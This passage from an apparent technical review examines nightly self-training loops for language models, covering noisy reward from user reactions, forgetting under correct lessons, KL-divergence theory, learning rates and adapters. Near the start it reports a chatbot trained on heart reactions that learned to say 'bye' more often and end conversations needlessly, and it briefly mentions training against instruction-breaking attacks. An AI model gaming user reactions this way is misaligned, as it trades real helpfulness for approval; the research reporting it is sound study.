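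A mistake on the first night does so much damage because there are few other lessons to outweigh it. Runs that used a classifier had at most six lessons that night. Of these 20 runs, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher.

This comparison is better evidence than the overall correlation, because every run started from about the same level. Across 97 runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons usually scored lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81). But this correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model can produce almost nothing except failures. It weakens to −0.61 when the runs judged by the true outcome are excluded.

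The third classifier's success on WebShop is not an independent test. Kongsilp also designed the WebShop users, and the classifier's labelling guide includes a farewell almost identical to the one that the second classifier got wrong.

#### Reactions from real users

Real users' goodbyes can distort training too. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model partly to earn heart reactions in Meta's chatbot. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the strongest weight on hearts, the model received 28% more of them. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found the same bias towards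 friendly endings in thumbs-up reactions and decided not to use them as a direct reward.

A user's reply can be more useful if the trainer keeps its content instead of reducing it to a yes or no, because a reply like "I said size 9" shows what to change. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), the trainer shows the model the user's next message and uses the model's revised judgment to correct its original answer. Training on real conversations improved instruction following without making the model worse at other things. But these conversations came from an existing collection, so the study did not test a loop in which each update affects the next day's conversations.

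### What if the user cannot see the result?

WebShop's users know whether a purchase matches their request. In the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, however, the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees, so the customer may sincerely thank an agent that has broken a rule or charged the wrong card.

Kongsilp tested models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for 30 days. The judge was either the true outcome or the third classifier, and each combination of model and judge was run three times. The models were trained on airline and retail tasks, and the tests also included telecom tasks, which were not used in training.

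Before any training, the classifier accepted 34 of 292 conversations, and 20 of the 34 were failures. On retail tasks it accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so it was a useful filter. On airline tasks it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures, which is worse than choosing at random. This may be partly because some airline requests should be refused, and customers are unlikely to be grateful for a refusal.

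During training, 80% of the lessons the classifier accepted came from tasks the agent had failed. For example, one customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer said that was all they needed. The classifier had classified the customer's reaction correctly, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (no practice) | Lessons per day | Correct lessons |
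|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 5.3 | 100% |
| 1.7B, customer's reaction | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 2.6 | 20% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 5.2 | 100% |
| 0.6B, customer's reaction | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 2.4 | 20% |

The larger model lost almost all of its ability to do airline tasks when it learned from customers' reactions. The smaller model's scores on the practised tasks did not change, although its lessons were just as bad. Kongsilp attributes this to the smaller model having little to learn from, but it had nearly as many lessons per day as the larger one, so the difference remains unexplained.

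### When correct lessons are unbalanced or scarce

When answers were judged by their true outcome, every lesson was correct, but the larger model's score still fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks and from 23% to 13% overall. About 72% of its lessons came from airline tasks, even though there were more than twice as many retail tasks to practise on. The model succeeded more often on airline tasks, and a filter that keeps only successes favours tasks the model can already do. The next section explains why this kind of forgetting can happen even when every lesson is correct.

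The telecom decline is larger than the test's noise, which Kongsilp puts at about 10 percentage points, but the same model's changes on airline and retail tasks are within it. One airline task is worth 5 points, so the rise from 28% to 35% is between one and two tasks. It is unclear whether the imbalance caused the telecom decline, because average telecom scores fell under both judges and for both models, and no run used a balanced mix of lessons. There was also no comparison run without training, so each decline is relative to the model's own score on day 0.

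On WebShop, lessons that were mostly correct but rare led to a gradual decline. Kongsilp extended the runs with the third classifier to 60 days. Four of them had not collapsed by day 14, when they scored between 53 and 60. Their scores fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, while runs judged by the true outcome still scored about 62. Because the classifier accepted only clear approval, the four declining runs learned from about two attempts a day and used only 10–13% of their own successful attempts. The runs judged by the true outcome learned from 20 or 21 attempts a day.

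Kongsilp does not settle on a cause and suggests testing the true outcome with a limit of two lessons a day. One possible cause is that a few wrong lessons still got through. Between 2% and 10% of the lessons in these runs were wrong, or roughly 2 to 12 over 60 days, and a single wrong lesson had been enough to ruin other runs on the first night.

Another possibility is that the model trains on the same lessons too many times. The replay store holds 40 to 50 lessons, so when 20 new ones arrive each day, a lesson leaves after about two days. With two new ones a day, it stays for three weeks or more, and the model trains on it about ten times as often. The runs with the first classifier had even fewer lessons and mostly kept their gains, but they ended on day 14, before such an effect would have had much time to appear.

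Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found in another setting that replay can go on for too long. They trained Qwen3-8B on a stream of 100 conversations in which an attacker tried to make it break its instructions. A program scored the conversations, and updates on recent ones ran in the background. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, results improved as they raised the limit on an example's age from 1 to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. Self-distillation, which learns from written feedback, still worked at 50. It raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 27.2% to 75.2%, and on earlier parts of the stream the final model was only 4.2 points below its best score. The instability came from reinforcement learning on answers that an older version of the model had written, whereas Kongsilp mainly used supervised fine-tuning, so this result only hints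 at a cause for the decline on WebShop.

### Do other long-running loops decline?

Several studies report steady improvement, usually over a handful of rounds. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), Qwen3-4B attempted planning problems, and the researchers discarded the failed solutions and trained the next version on the rest, mixed with the original data. Within five versions, performance more than doubled on every type of problem. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports consistent gains over successive rounds in text-based games, with no loss on tasks unlike those in training.

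These results agree with the WebShop runs that used the true outcome. But five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline. The year-long self-judged runs peaked around their sixth night, so self-judgment would have looked successful if Kongsilp had stopped after five.

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to store new information from its prompt in its weights. The main results cover two rounds, but an appendix extends the test to four and reveals problems in the later rounds. In one setting, the number of distinct outputs per 100 samples fell from 82 after the second round to 5 after the fourth, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. In another, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 6.7% in the third round, although the outputs were still varied. Detecting both problems required measuring both accuracy and the number of distinct outputs.

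The length of the test matters just as much in studies where models learn from users. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the replies of simulated users, who wanted, for example, homework answers that did not look machine-written. The model learned their preferences in about 10 sessions on average. The researchers considered a preference learned once the model's first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. This measures how fast the model learns, not whether it would still meet the preference a month later.

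*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger model, Kimi-K2.5, in simulations of 14 and 30 working days. The system wrote reusable instructions after failures and trained an adapter while the user was away. In the 14-day simulation, the share of file-editing tasks that passed every automatic check rose from about 9% on the first four days to 100% on days 12 and 14. The 14-day average was 51.9%, compared with 33.8% for the written instructions alone and 18.2% for the original model.

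In the 30-day simulation, the weight updates made the model better at file tasks and slightly worse at multiple-choice questions, which Xia and colleagues attribute to a shift towards carrying out file operations. Scores fell towards the end for every version of the system, including those without weight updates. The tasks got harder each day, so this decline is not evidence of forgetting.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports repeated nightly changes without collapse. The agent rewrites its own weights, and the system keeps each night's change only if it beats the previous version on a reserved set of practice tasks. Only one change passed, and its benefit lasted through the following nights. This supports testing updates before keeping them, but a single accepted update is little evidence of how hundreds would interact.

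The longest record with real users comes from Nie and colleagues, who made 15 versions of a social chatbot over 15 months. Their training starts from the same Llama 3.1 model each time instead of adding one nightly update to another, so it does not test how updates accumulate, which is what Kongsilp studied.

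## Why can a model forget when every lesson is correct?

In Kongsilp's customer-service test, models trained only on successful attempts still got much worse at the telecom tasks they weren't trained on. A better verifier could not have prevented this, because a verifier only checks answers, and forgetting depends on how the update changes weights that other skills also use.

For a small update, a short formula describes the effect. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the lesson and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the loss on some older skill. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on the older skill is approximately

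$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

Training on a correct answer can still harm an older skill. The lesson improves that skill if its loss gradient points in broadly the same direction as the skill's, and harms it if the two point in opposite directions. The harm also depends on how far the lesson moves the model, and the model's own answers tend to move it less than answers from other sources.

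### How far is the model from always being right?

Suppose the model's answers to a question follow the distribution $\pi$, and a share $p$ of them is right. Throwing away the wrong ones leaves the distribution $\pi_{\text{acc}}(y) = \pi(y)/p$ over the right answers. Its distance from the model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{acc}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{acc}}(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)/p}{\pi(y)} = \log \frac{1}{p}$$

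This is 0.69 nats at a pass rate of 50%, 2.3 at 10% and 4.6 at 1%.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that no other distribution that is always correct lies closer to the model in this direction of KL. For any distribution $q$ that contains only right answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{acc}}) + \log \frac{1}{p}$$

and the first term on the right is zero only if $q$ equals $\pi_{\text{acc}}$.

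As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. All four of these training targets are perfectly correct:

| Training target | Distance from the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own right answers (60% A, 40% B) | 0.69 nats |
| Always method A | 1.20 nats |
| Always method B | 1.61 nats |
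| A textbook solution that the model would write once in a million tries | 13.8 nats |

In the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$, all four distances are infinite because each target gives wrong answers zero probability. Real training never gets that far, so it makes more sense to compare models with the same, imperfect success rate. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that the closest model with success rate $\alpha$ in this direction raises the probability of every right answer by one factor and lowers that of every wrong answer by another. Its distance is $p \log \frac{p}{\alpha} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-\alpha}$, or 0.51 nats for a rise from 50% to 90%. A model's own accepted answers also keep the right answers in their original proportions, so learning from them requires little change to the model, measured in either direction.

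### A step on fresh answers is a policy-gradient step

Policy-gradient methods are the standard way to do reinforcement learning with language models. They change the weights in the direction that raises the average reward. If a right answer has reward 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is $p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = p \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{acc}}}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

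The last expectation is the average step that supervised fine-tuning takes on freshly accepted answers. The two methods therefore move the weights in the same direction and differ only in step size.

The size of the training step depends on how the loop samples answers. If it draws one answer per question and skips the question when the verifier rejects that answer, the average step equals the policy gradient in both direction and size. If it keeps sampling until an answer passes, the average step for each question is $1/p$ times as large, where $p$ is the question's pass rate. A question with a 1% pass rate then has 100 times the influence it would have under ordinary policy gradients.

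### What changes when the loop stores its answers?

The equation holds on average for answers sampled from the current weights. Many training loops instead store an accepted answer and train on it several times.

If the model already gets a question right every time, its pass rate cannot rise, so the average training step on fresh answers is zero. Each answer still pulls the model towards that answer's wording, but the pulls of different answers cancel out. If the loop trains repeatedly on one stored answer, no other answers cancel its pull.

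Suppose the stored answer has 500 tokens and a loss of 0.3 nats per token, for a total of 150 nats. A model that wrote this exact text every time would then have a KL divergence of 150 nats from the current model. If the current model's pass rate is 50%, correctness accounts for only 0.69 of those nats. The other 149 come from the wording, the order of the steps and other details that could differ in an equally good answer. Training normally stops long before the model writes only this text, but each repeated step moves it in that direction.

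Stored answers also become out of date. In the one-pass algorithm by Moradi and colleagues, the base model generates all the candidates. By question 500, the adapter is learning from answers that the updated model might no longer generate, which makes them off-policy even though they originally came from the same model.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests. In one version, each model answered the training questions before training began, and was then trained on its correct answers for two passes. This caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain on the target task. A lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain.

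In another version, the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the questions. It reached at least about the same accuracy as when trained on a larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting, so the answers don't have to be new at every step. But new answers are both more up to date and less repetitive, so the experiment cannot separate the harm of using old answers from that of repeating the same text.

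### Does distance from the base model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use in separate runs, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Some models learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Others learned by supervised fine-tuning on examples that were also largely correct. For mathematics, a stronger model wrote up to 16 solutions per question, and the researchers kept one with the right final answer.

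Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. With supervised fine-tuning, those scores fell as the new skill improved, most sharply in mathematics. Using a larger model did not prevent this, since supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off on chemistry questions.

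The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence KL(base‖fine-tuned), measured on questions from the new task. For the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.71$). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

They tested the idea more thoroughly on a toy problem. A small network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. It then trained further on the digits alone, where it only had to name a digit with the right parity, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. About 500 runs per method gave these results:

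| Predictor of forgetting | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖fine-tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned‖base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between distributions) on the new task | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

Measuring outputs instead of weights made a large difference here, but the direction of the KL divergence mattered little. Some models forgot after small weight changes, while others did not forget even after large ones.

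The toy problem also shows that two sets of correct labels can do different amounts of damage. Suppose the base model, given an even digit, answers with each of the five even digits equally often. Training on labels with the same distribution doesn't change the model. Labeling every even digit 0 is just as correct, but it puts the labels $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ nats from the base model.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether forgetting depends on how far training moves the model. They calculated which correct labels would move it least, and training on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a related test, they trained one network on the outputs of another that had learned by reinforcement learning, and it retained as much of its earlier ability as the other had. Both results suggest that what the model learns to output affects forgetting more than the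 training algorithm does.

The oracle labels are the base model's own accepted answers: its probabilities for the right digits, rescaled to add up to 1. This seems to conflict with the result of Chen and colleagues, whose models forgot a lot after training on that kind of answer. A likely explanation is that the two cases differ in the number of possible answers. With only ten digits, the sampled labels can reproduce the base model's proportions. A sample of long written solutions covers only a tiny part of what a language model might write, so repeated training on it shifts the model towards those particular texts. The oracle test therefore provides little evidence about loops that store a few long answers.

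### Is it on-policy sampling or learning from mistakes?

Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain why it forgets less. It trains on the current model's answers, and it usually makes wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry questions by comparing four methods:

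| Method | Who writes the right answers | Trains against wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning | The current model | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No | Low |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | No | High |
| SimPO, which compares right and wrong answers | Another model | Yes | High |

Of the four methods, 1–0 Reinforce is closest to a self-training loop that ignores rejected answers, because it samples from the current model and trains only on correct answers. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so such a loop doesn't need to train on its wrong answers to preserve old skills. But 1–0 Reinforce samples new answers throughout training, so this result doesn't cover a loop that retrains on the same accepted answers every night.

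Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a competing explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. With supervised fine-tuning, final accuracy averaged 10.4 points below each task's best score, compared with 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMMU, a general test not used in training, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

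Lai and colleagues credit selective updates, although Shenfeld and colleagues describe their work as crediting negative examples. Because GRPO scores each answer relative to the average for its question, the update is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong. Training therefore concentrates on questions the model can sometimes answer, and makes few disruptive changes for those beyond its ability. An earlier version of Lai and colleagues' paper derived a formula in which the expected damage is proportional to the variance of the reward. For a pass/fail reward with probability $p$ of passing, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 1/4.

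A loop that trains only on accepted answers has half of this protection, because it makes no update when every answer is wrong but still trains on questions it always gets right. Training on those questions is probably not a serious problem, since 1–0 Reinforce does it too and did not forget more than GRPO.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison, and their results are less clear-cut. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were as follows, in percentage points:

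| Training method | Instruction following: gain / loss elsewhere | Arithmetic puzzle: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on a larger model's correct answers | 25.2 / 27.8 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Reward for right answers only | 17.8 / 7.7 | 7.5 / none |
| GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 60.4 / none |

On instruction following, GRPO and the simpler on-policy method learned about the same amount, but GRPO forgot less. GRPO's comparison between answers may therefore add some protection, although most of the reduction in forgetting relative to supervised fine-tuning remains without it. On the puzzle, the simpler method learned so little that its lack of forgetting is weak evidence.

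Lai and colleagues also changed more than the training method in their experiments. Their supervised runs used ten times the learning rate of the reinforcement learning runs, and batches of 24 examples instead of 512. These settings could have caused part of the difference in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for both methods and compared models at equal performance, which makes their conclusion about on-policy sampling more convincing.

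On-policy sampling does not prevent forgetting, though. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that the tasks used by Lai and colleagues were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material before. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five newer tasks, including navigation, medical images and financial charts. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 59.3% right after training on each task to 48.5% after training on all five. The model forgot more with supervised fine-tuning, where accuracy fell from 62.8% to 40.3%.

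### Should we measure drift on new questions or old ones?

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, October 2026) casts doubt on whether the KL divergence on new questions predicts forgetting. If it does, an operator can estimate the damage without testing any old skills. Wu taught a model with 125 billion backbone parameters to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, with 5,000 examples per language. The examples came from an existing dataset, so the model was not training on its own answers.

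Wu compared the vectors from which the model computes its next token before and after training. Generic drift is how much these vectors changed on maths and code problems since the base model. Drift on a learned task is how much they changed on that task's own questions since the model finished learning it. Both are percentages of the size of the original vectors. The study put the updates in three different parts of the model:

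| Where training changed the model | Generic drift | Drift on learned tasks | Rise in loss on learned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A built-in memory table | 21% | 39% | 0.31 |
| One adapter for all seven languages | 68% | 38% | 0.30 |
| A new adapter for each language, merged into the weights | 50% | 30% | 0.16 |

The memory table had by far the lowest generic drift but forgot the learned languages as much as the single adapter did. Across 18 combinations of language and method, forgetting closely followed drift on the language's own questions (rank correlation $\rho = 0.85$). In a similar test on Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.71. Training order may explain part of this relationship, because more training followed the earlier languages, leaving more time for both drift and forgetting. The main experiment used only one order of languages and one random seed.

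Large generic drift was not always harmful either. With the single adapter, drift on the maths problems reached 97%, and correct solutions fell from 71 to 32 out of 128. With merged adapters, drift reached 64%, but correct solutions rose to 94. In both cases, much of the change came from whether the model finished with an answer the scoring program could read.

These results are compatible with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, who tested skills the base model already had, while Wu's correlation concerns languages the model had just learned. Wu also did not use KL divergence on the new task as a predictor, and generic drift is a different measure.

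Luo and colleagues provide a way to connect them. They prove that the loss of performance on an old task is at most

$$B \sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\, D_{\text{old}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL(old model‖new model) per token on the old task's questions. For answers of up to 500 tokens with a pass/fail reward, an average of 0.0001 nats per token guarantees a loss of no more than 16 percentage points. At 0.004 nats, the limit is 100 points and the guarantee is empty. The formula is therefore more useful for showing where to measure than for predicting how much a model will forget.

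The KL divergence on new questions can stand in for $D_{\text{old}}$ only if the old and new tasks are similar enough. In the runs by Shenfeld and colleagues, the competing methods trained the same network on the same new task, so a larger shift on the new questions probably came with a larger shift on the old ones. The memory table breaks this connection because the model looks up its rows by short token sequences. Maths and code problems rarely contain the sequences whose rows training changed, whereas the seven language tasks share many of them, including the standard wording of the prompt.

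An experiment by Luo and colleagues supports this explanation. During reinforcement learning, they discouraged changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. The model learned each new task almost as well as it did without this restriction, drifted much less on the old tasks' questions, and finished with an average accuracy of 67.3% instead of 55.9%.

A large KL divergence on new questions is a useful warning for an operator, but a small one does not show that an update is safe. Showing that requires testing on old questions, and nobody can list all the skills that matter for a general assistant. Some disagreement between studies also remains. Chen and colleagues studied the loss of existing skills, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, but found that KL divergence was not always connected to forgetting.

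### Why would a shift on new questions damage unrelated skills?

Nobody has a full explanation. In the toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues compared individual training steps and found that those with a larger KL change on digits tended to point more in the direction that worsens performance on clothing. This is the effect in the formula at the start of this section, but it does not explain why the two are linked. The researchers suggest that the skills may share internal representations or compete for limited capacity.

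Their other measurements fit the idea of shared representations. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the internal geometry of a model after reinforcement learning still closely matched the base model's, with a similarity of 0.94 (1 means identical). After supervised fine-tuning to about the same accuracy, the similarity was 0.56. These measurements show that the representations changed, but not which changes caused the forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) tests whether models that remember more also preserve the internal circuits that perform the old tasks.

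The existing theory leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that a language model's skills share weights. Chen and colleagues simulated a model as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training on the new task took probability away from the old curve, while on-policy training mostly moved the new curve and left the old one intact. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for curves that are far apart, where on-policy training has only an exponentially small effect on the old one. In both cases, however, each curve has its own parameters. A language model uses many of the same weights for French and for tax law, so two skills can interfere with each other even when they produce completely different text.

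### Do these findings apply to thousands of small updates?

The evidence comes from single training runs or sequences of five to seven tasks. A loop that trains every night makes hundreds of updates a year, and one that trains after every question could make thousands a day.

Limiting each update separately may not be enough, because the KL divergence from the base model can be much larger than the sum of the divergences between successive versions. Suppose a model gives two answers equal chances, and each update raises the first answer's chance by one percentage point. After 40 updates, that chance is 90%. The 40 divergences between successive versions add up to about 0.011 nats, but KL(base‖updated) is 0.51 nats, about 46 times as much. Newly accepted answers are close to the current model, which may already be far from the base model.

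Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated policy-gradient steps end at the always-correct model closest to the starting point. But the proof assumes a fixed task and a family of models with a simpler shape than neural networks have. In deployment, the questions keep changing, and the proof doesn't rule out slow drift away from the base model.

Successive updates can also partly undo one another. In Wu's experiment, the single adapter's squared drift on maths problems after seven languages was 56% of the sum of the squared changes from each language. It would have been 100% if the changes had been in unrelated directions, and 700% if they had been equal and in the same direction. Drift still grew from 46% after the first language to 97% after the seventh, and seven data points are too few to tell whether it would level off.

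Accuracy may not reveal the change at first. If a model always writes the token with the highest score, it keeps writing the right token as long as that token scores higher than every other. Wu derives exactly how drift reduces the right token's lead. If the lead starts at 2.0 and each update reduces it by 0.01, the answer stays the same for 199 updates and changes soon afterwards, although the model's confidence in it has been falling since the first update.

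Kongsilp's year-long run with correct lessons comes closest to testing the forgetting laws over many updates, but its scores cover only the shopping tasks the model practised. A full test would also require regular measurements of KL divergence from the base model and of skills the model never practises.

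## Do low learning rates, small adapters and replay prevent forgetting?

A better verifier cannot prevent this kind of forgetting, so operators try to limit the update with a low learning rate, a small adapter, replay of older material, or a penalty for moving away from the base model.

### Learning rates

A lower learning rate $\eta$ makes each update smaller, but the updates still add up if the operator keeps them. After $n$ updates of length $\eta g$, the weights have moved $\eta g n$ if they all point the same way, or around $\eta g \sqrt{n}$ if their directions are random.

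Suppose each update moves the weights by 1 unit, and the operator will tolerate a drift of 100 units. The weights reach this limit after 100 updates if all the updates point in the same direction, and after 10,000 if they point in random directions. Halving the learning rate raises these numbers to 200 and 40,000. A lower rate therefore delays drift but does not cap it.

Lowering the learning rate also slows learning. Useful lessons move the weights in a consistent direction, so at half the rate the model needs about twice as many updates to learn the same amount. After those updates, the consistent part of the drift is as large as it would have been at the full rate, and only the random part is smaller, by 29%.

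Marek, Cho and colleagues reported similar diminishing returns in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). They trained models with 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish, stopping each time at the same level of Spanish. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting up to a point. After that, halving the rate doubled the number of training steps without further reducing forgetting.

#### Why small gradients can still cause large steps

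In plain gradient descent, a lesson the model already knows has a small gradient and hardly changes the weights. Most trainers of language models use the Adam optimiser instead, which rescales each weight's step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the gradient is always 1, the fraction is about 1 and the weight moves by about $\eta$. If the gradient is always 0.001, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are both 1,000 times smaller, so the weight still moves by about $\eta$.

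A small gradient produces a small step if it follows much larger ones, because $\hat v$, the running average of squared gradients, still includes them. But a loop that restarts the optimiser every night, or for every question, resets this average. The first step after each restart then moves almost every trainable weight by the full $\eta$, even if the model had little to learn.

With Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, a single weight can move by about 0.004 in a night of 40 steps. Over a year (14,600 steps), it could move by 1.46 if every step went in the same direction, or by around 0.012 if the directions were random.

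An experiment in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows that random weight updates can also do damage. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unfiltered replies. At every practical learning rate, the model became worse at following instructions. On average, such data should not change the model, but each finite batch still moves the weights a little, and the stored replies then no longer match what the model would write.

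#### Constant and decaying rates

In the same experiment, lowering the learning rate steadily to zero stopped the decline, but the model did not recover what it had lost. That schedule covers a single training run. If a nightly loop starts at the full rate and lowers it by morning, the average rate is the same every night, so drift can continue to build up.

A learning rate that falls over the whole life of the loop limits drift, but it also limits learning. If the rate halves every four nights, as in one of Kongsilp's adapter designs, all training, however long the loop runs, adds up to no more than eight nights at the full rate. After 40 nights, a lesson moves the weights about a thousandth as far as it would have on the first night, so the model is stable mainly because it has almost stopped learning.

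Raising the rate again may not fully restore a model's ability to learn. According to Marek and colleagues, Yano and colleagues found that models learn better from fine-tuning if their original training did not use learning-rate decay.

#### Adjusting the rate to the lesson

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) lower the learning rate only for batches with high loss. They prove that, for plain gradient descent, the damage one step does to old skills is at most roughly proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the batch's loss. Their schedule, FINCH, therefore sets $\eta = \kappa/\sqrt{L}$, up to a maximum. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1.

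They compared several safeguards on models learning facts about 200 invented authors. The general tests covered common sense, knowledge and instruction following:

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 points | 83.3% | −9.0 points |
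| Lower learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |
| Adapter | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| Averaging with the base model | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |

The lower rate prevented most of the forgetting, but the models learned only about half as much. FINCH avoided this trade-off. Prashant and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best score on the new facts, so the other methods might have caused less forgetting with more cautious settings.

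FINCH may help a self-training loop less, because a model's own answers have a low loss from the start and the schedule would set a high learning rate for them. Training repeatedly on one stored answer would lower the loss and raise the rate further, up to the maximum. The proof also does not cover Adam, which Prashant and colleagues used in their experiments.

No single learning rate is safe for every model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links longer pretraining to "sharper" models, whose loss changes more for the same size of weight update. Such models learn new material and forget old material more readily.

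### Small adapters

With an adapter, a layer turns an input $x$ into

$$W_0 x + s\,BAx$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen original matrix, $B$ and $A$ are the two thin matrices, and $s$ is a fixed scale. Removing the second term resets the model, but while the adapter is active, it adds $sBAx$ to the layer's output for every input, including questions that have nothing to do with the lessons. The output stays the same only if $BAx$ is zero. A rank-8 adapter responds to just eight directions in the input, but most inputs have some component along them.

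*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) states the standard view of adapters in its title. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (Zheng, Warichet and colleagues, 2026) points out that an adapter may preserve old skills partly because it has learned so little.

They taught Qwen3-4B 1,938 questions and answers about the geography of 14 small towns, with codes in place of all names so that the model could not already know the answers. QLoRA is LoRA on a compressed copy of the base model. The table shows each method at the saved version that came closest to 95% accuracy on reworded questions:

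| Method | Reworded questions answered correctly | General test scores retained |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| Rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| Rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

Higher-rank adapters also ended up further from the base model in both weights and KL divergence. The amount learned does not fully explain the forgetting. By the time the rank-64 adapter reached 81.0% accuracy, the model's general test scores had fallen by almost two thirds, compared with 2.5% for the rank-8 adapter at nearly the same accuracy.

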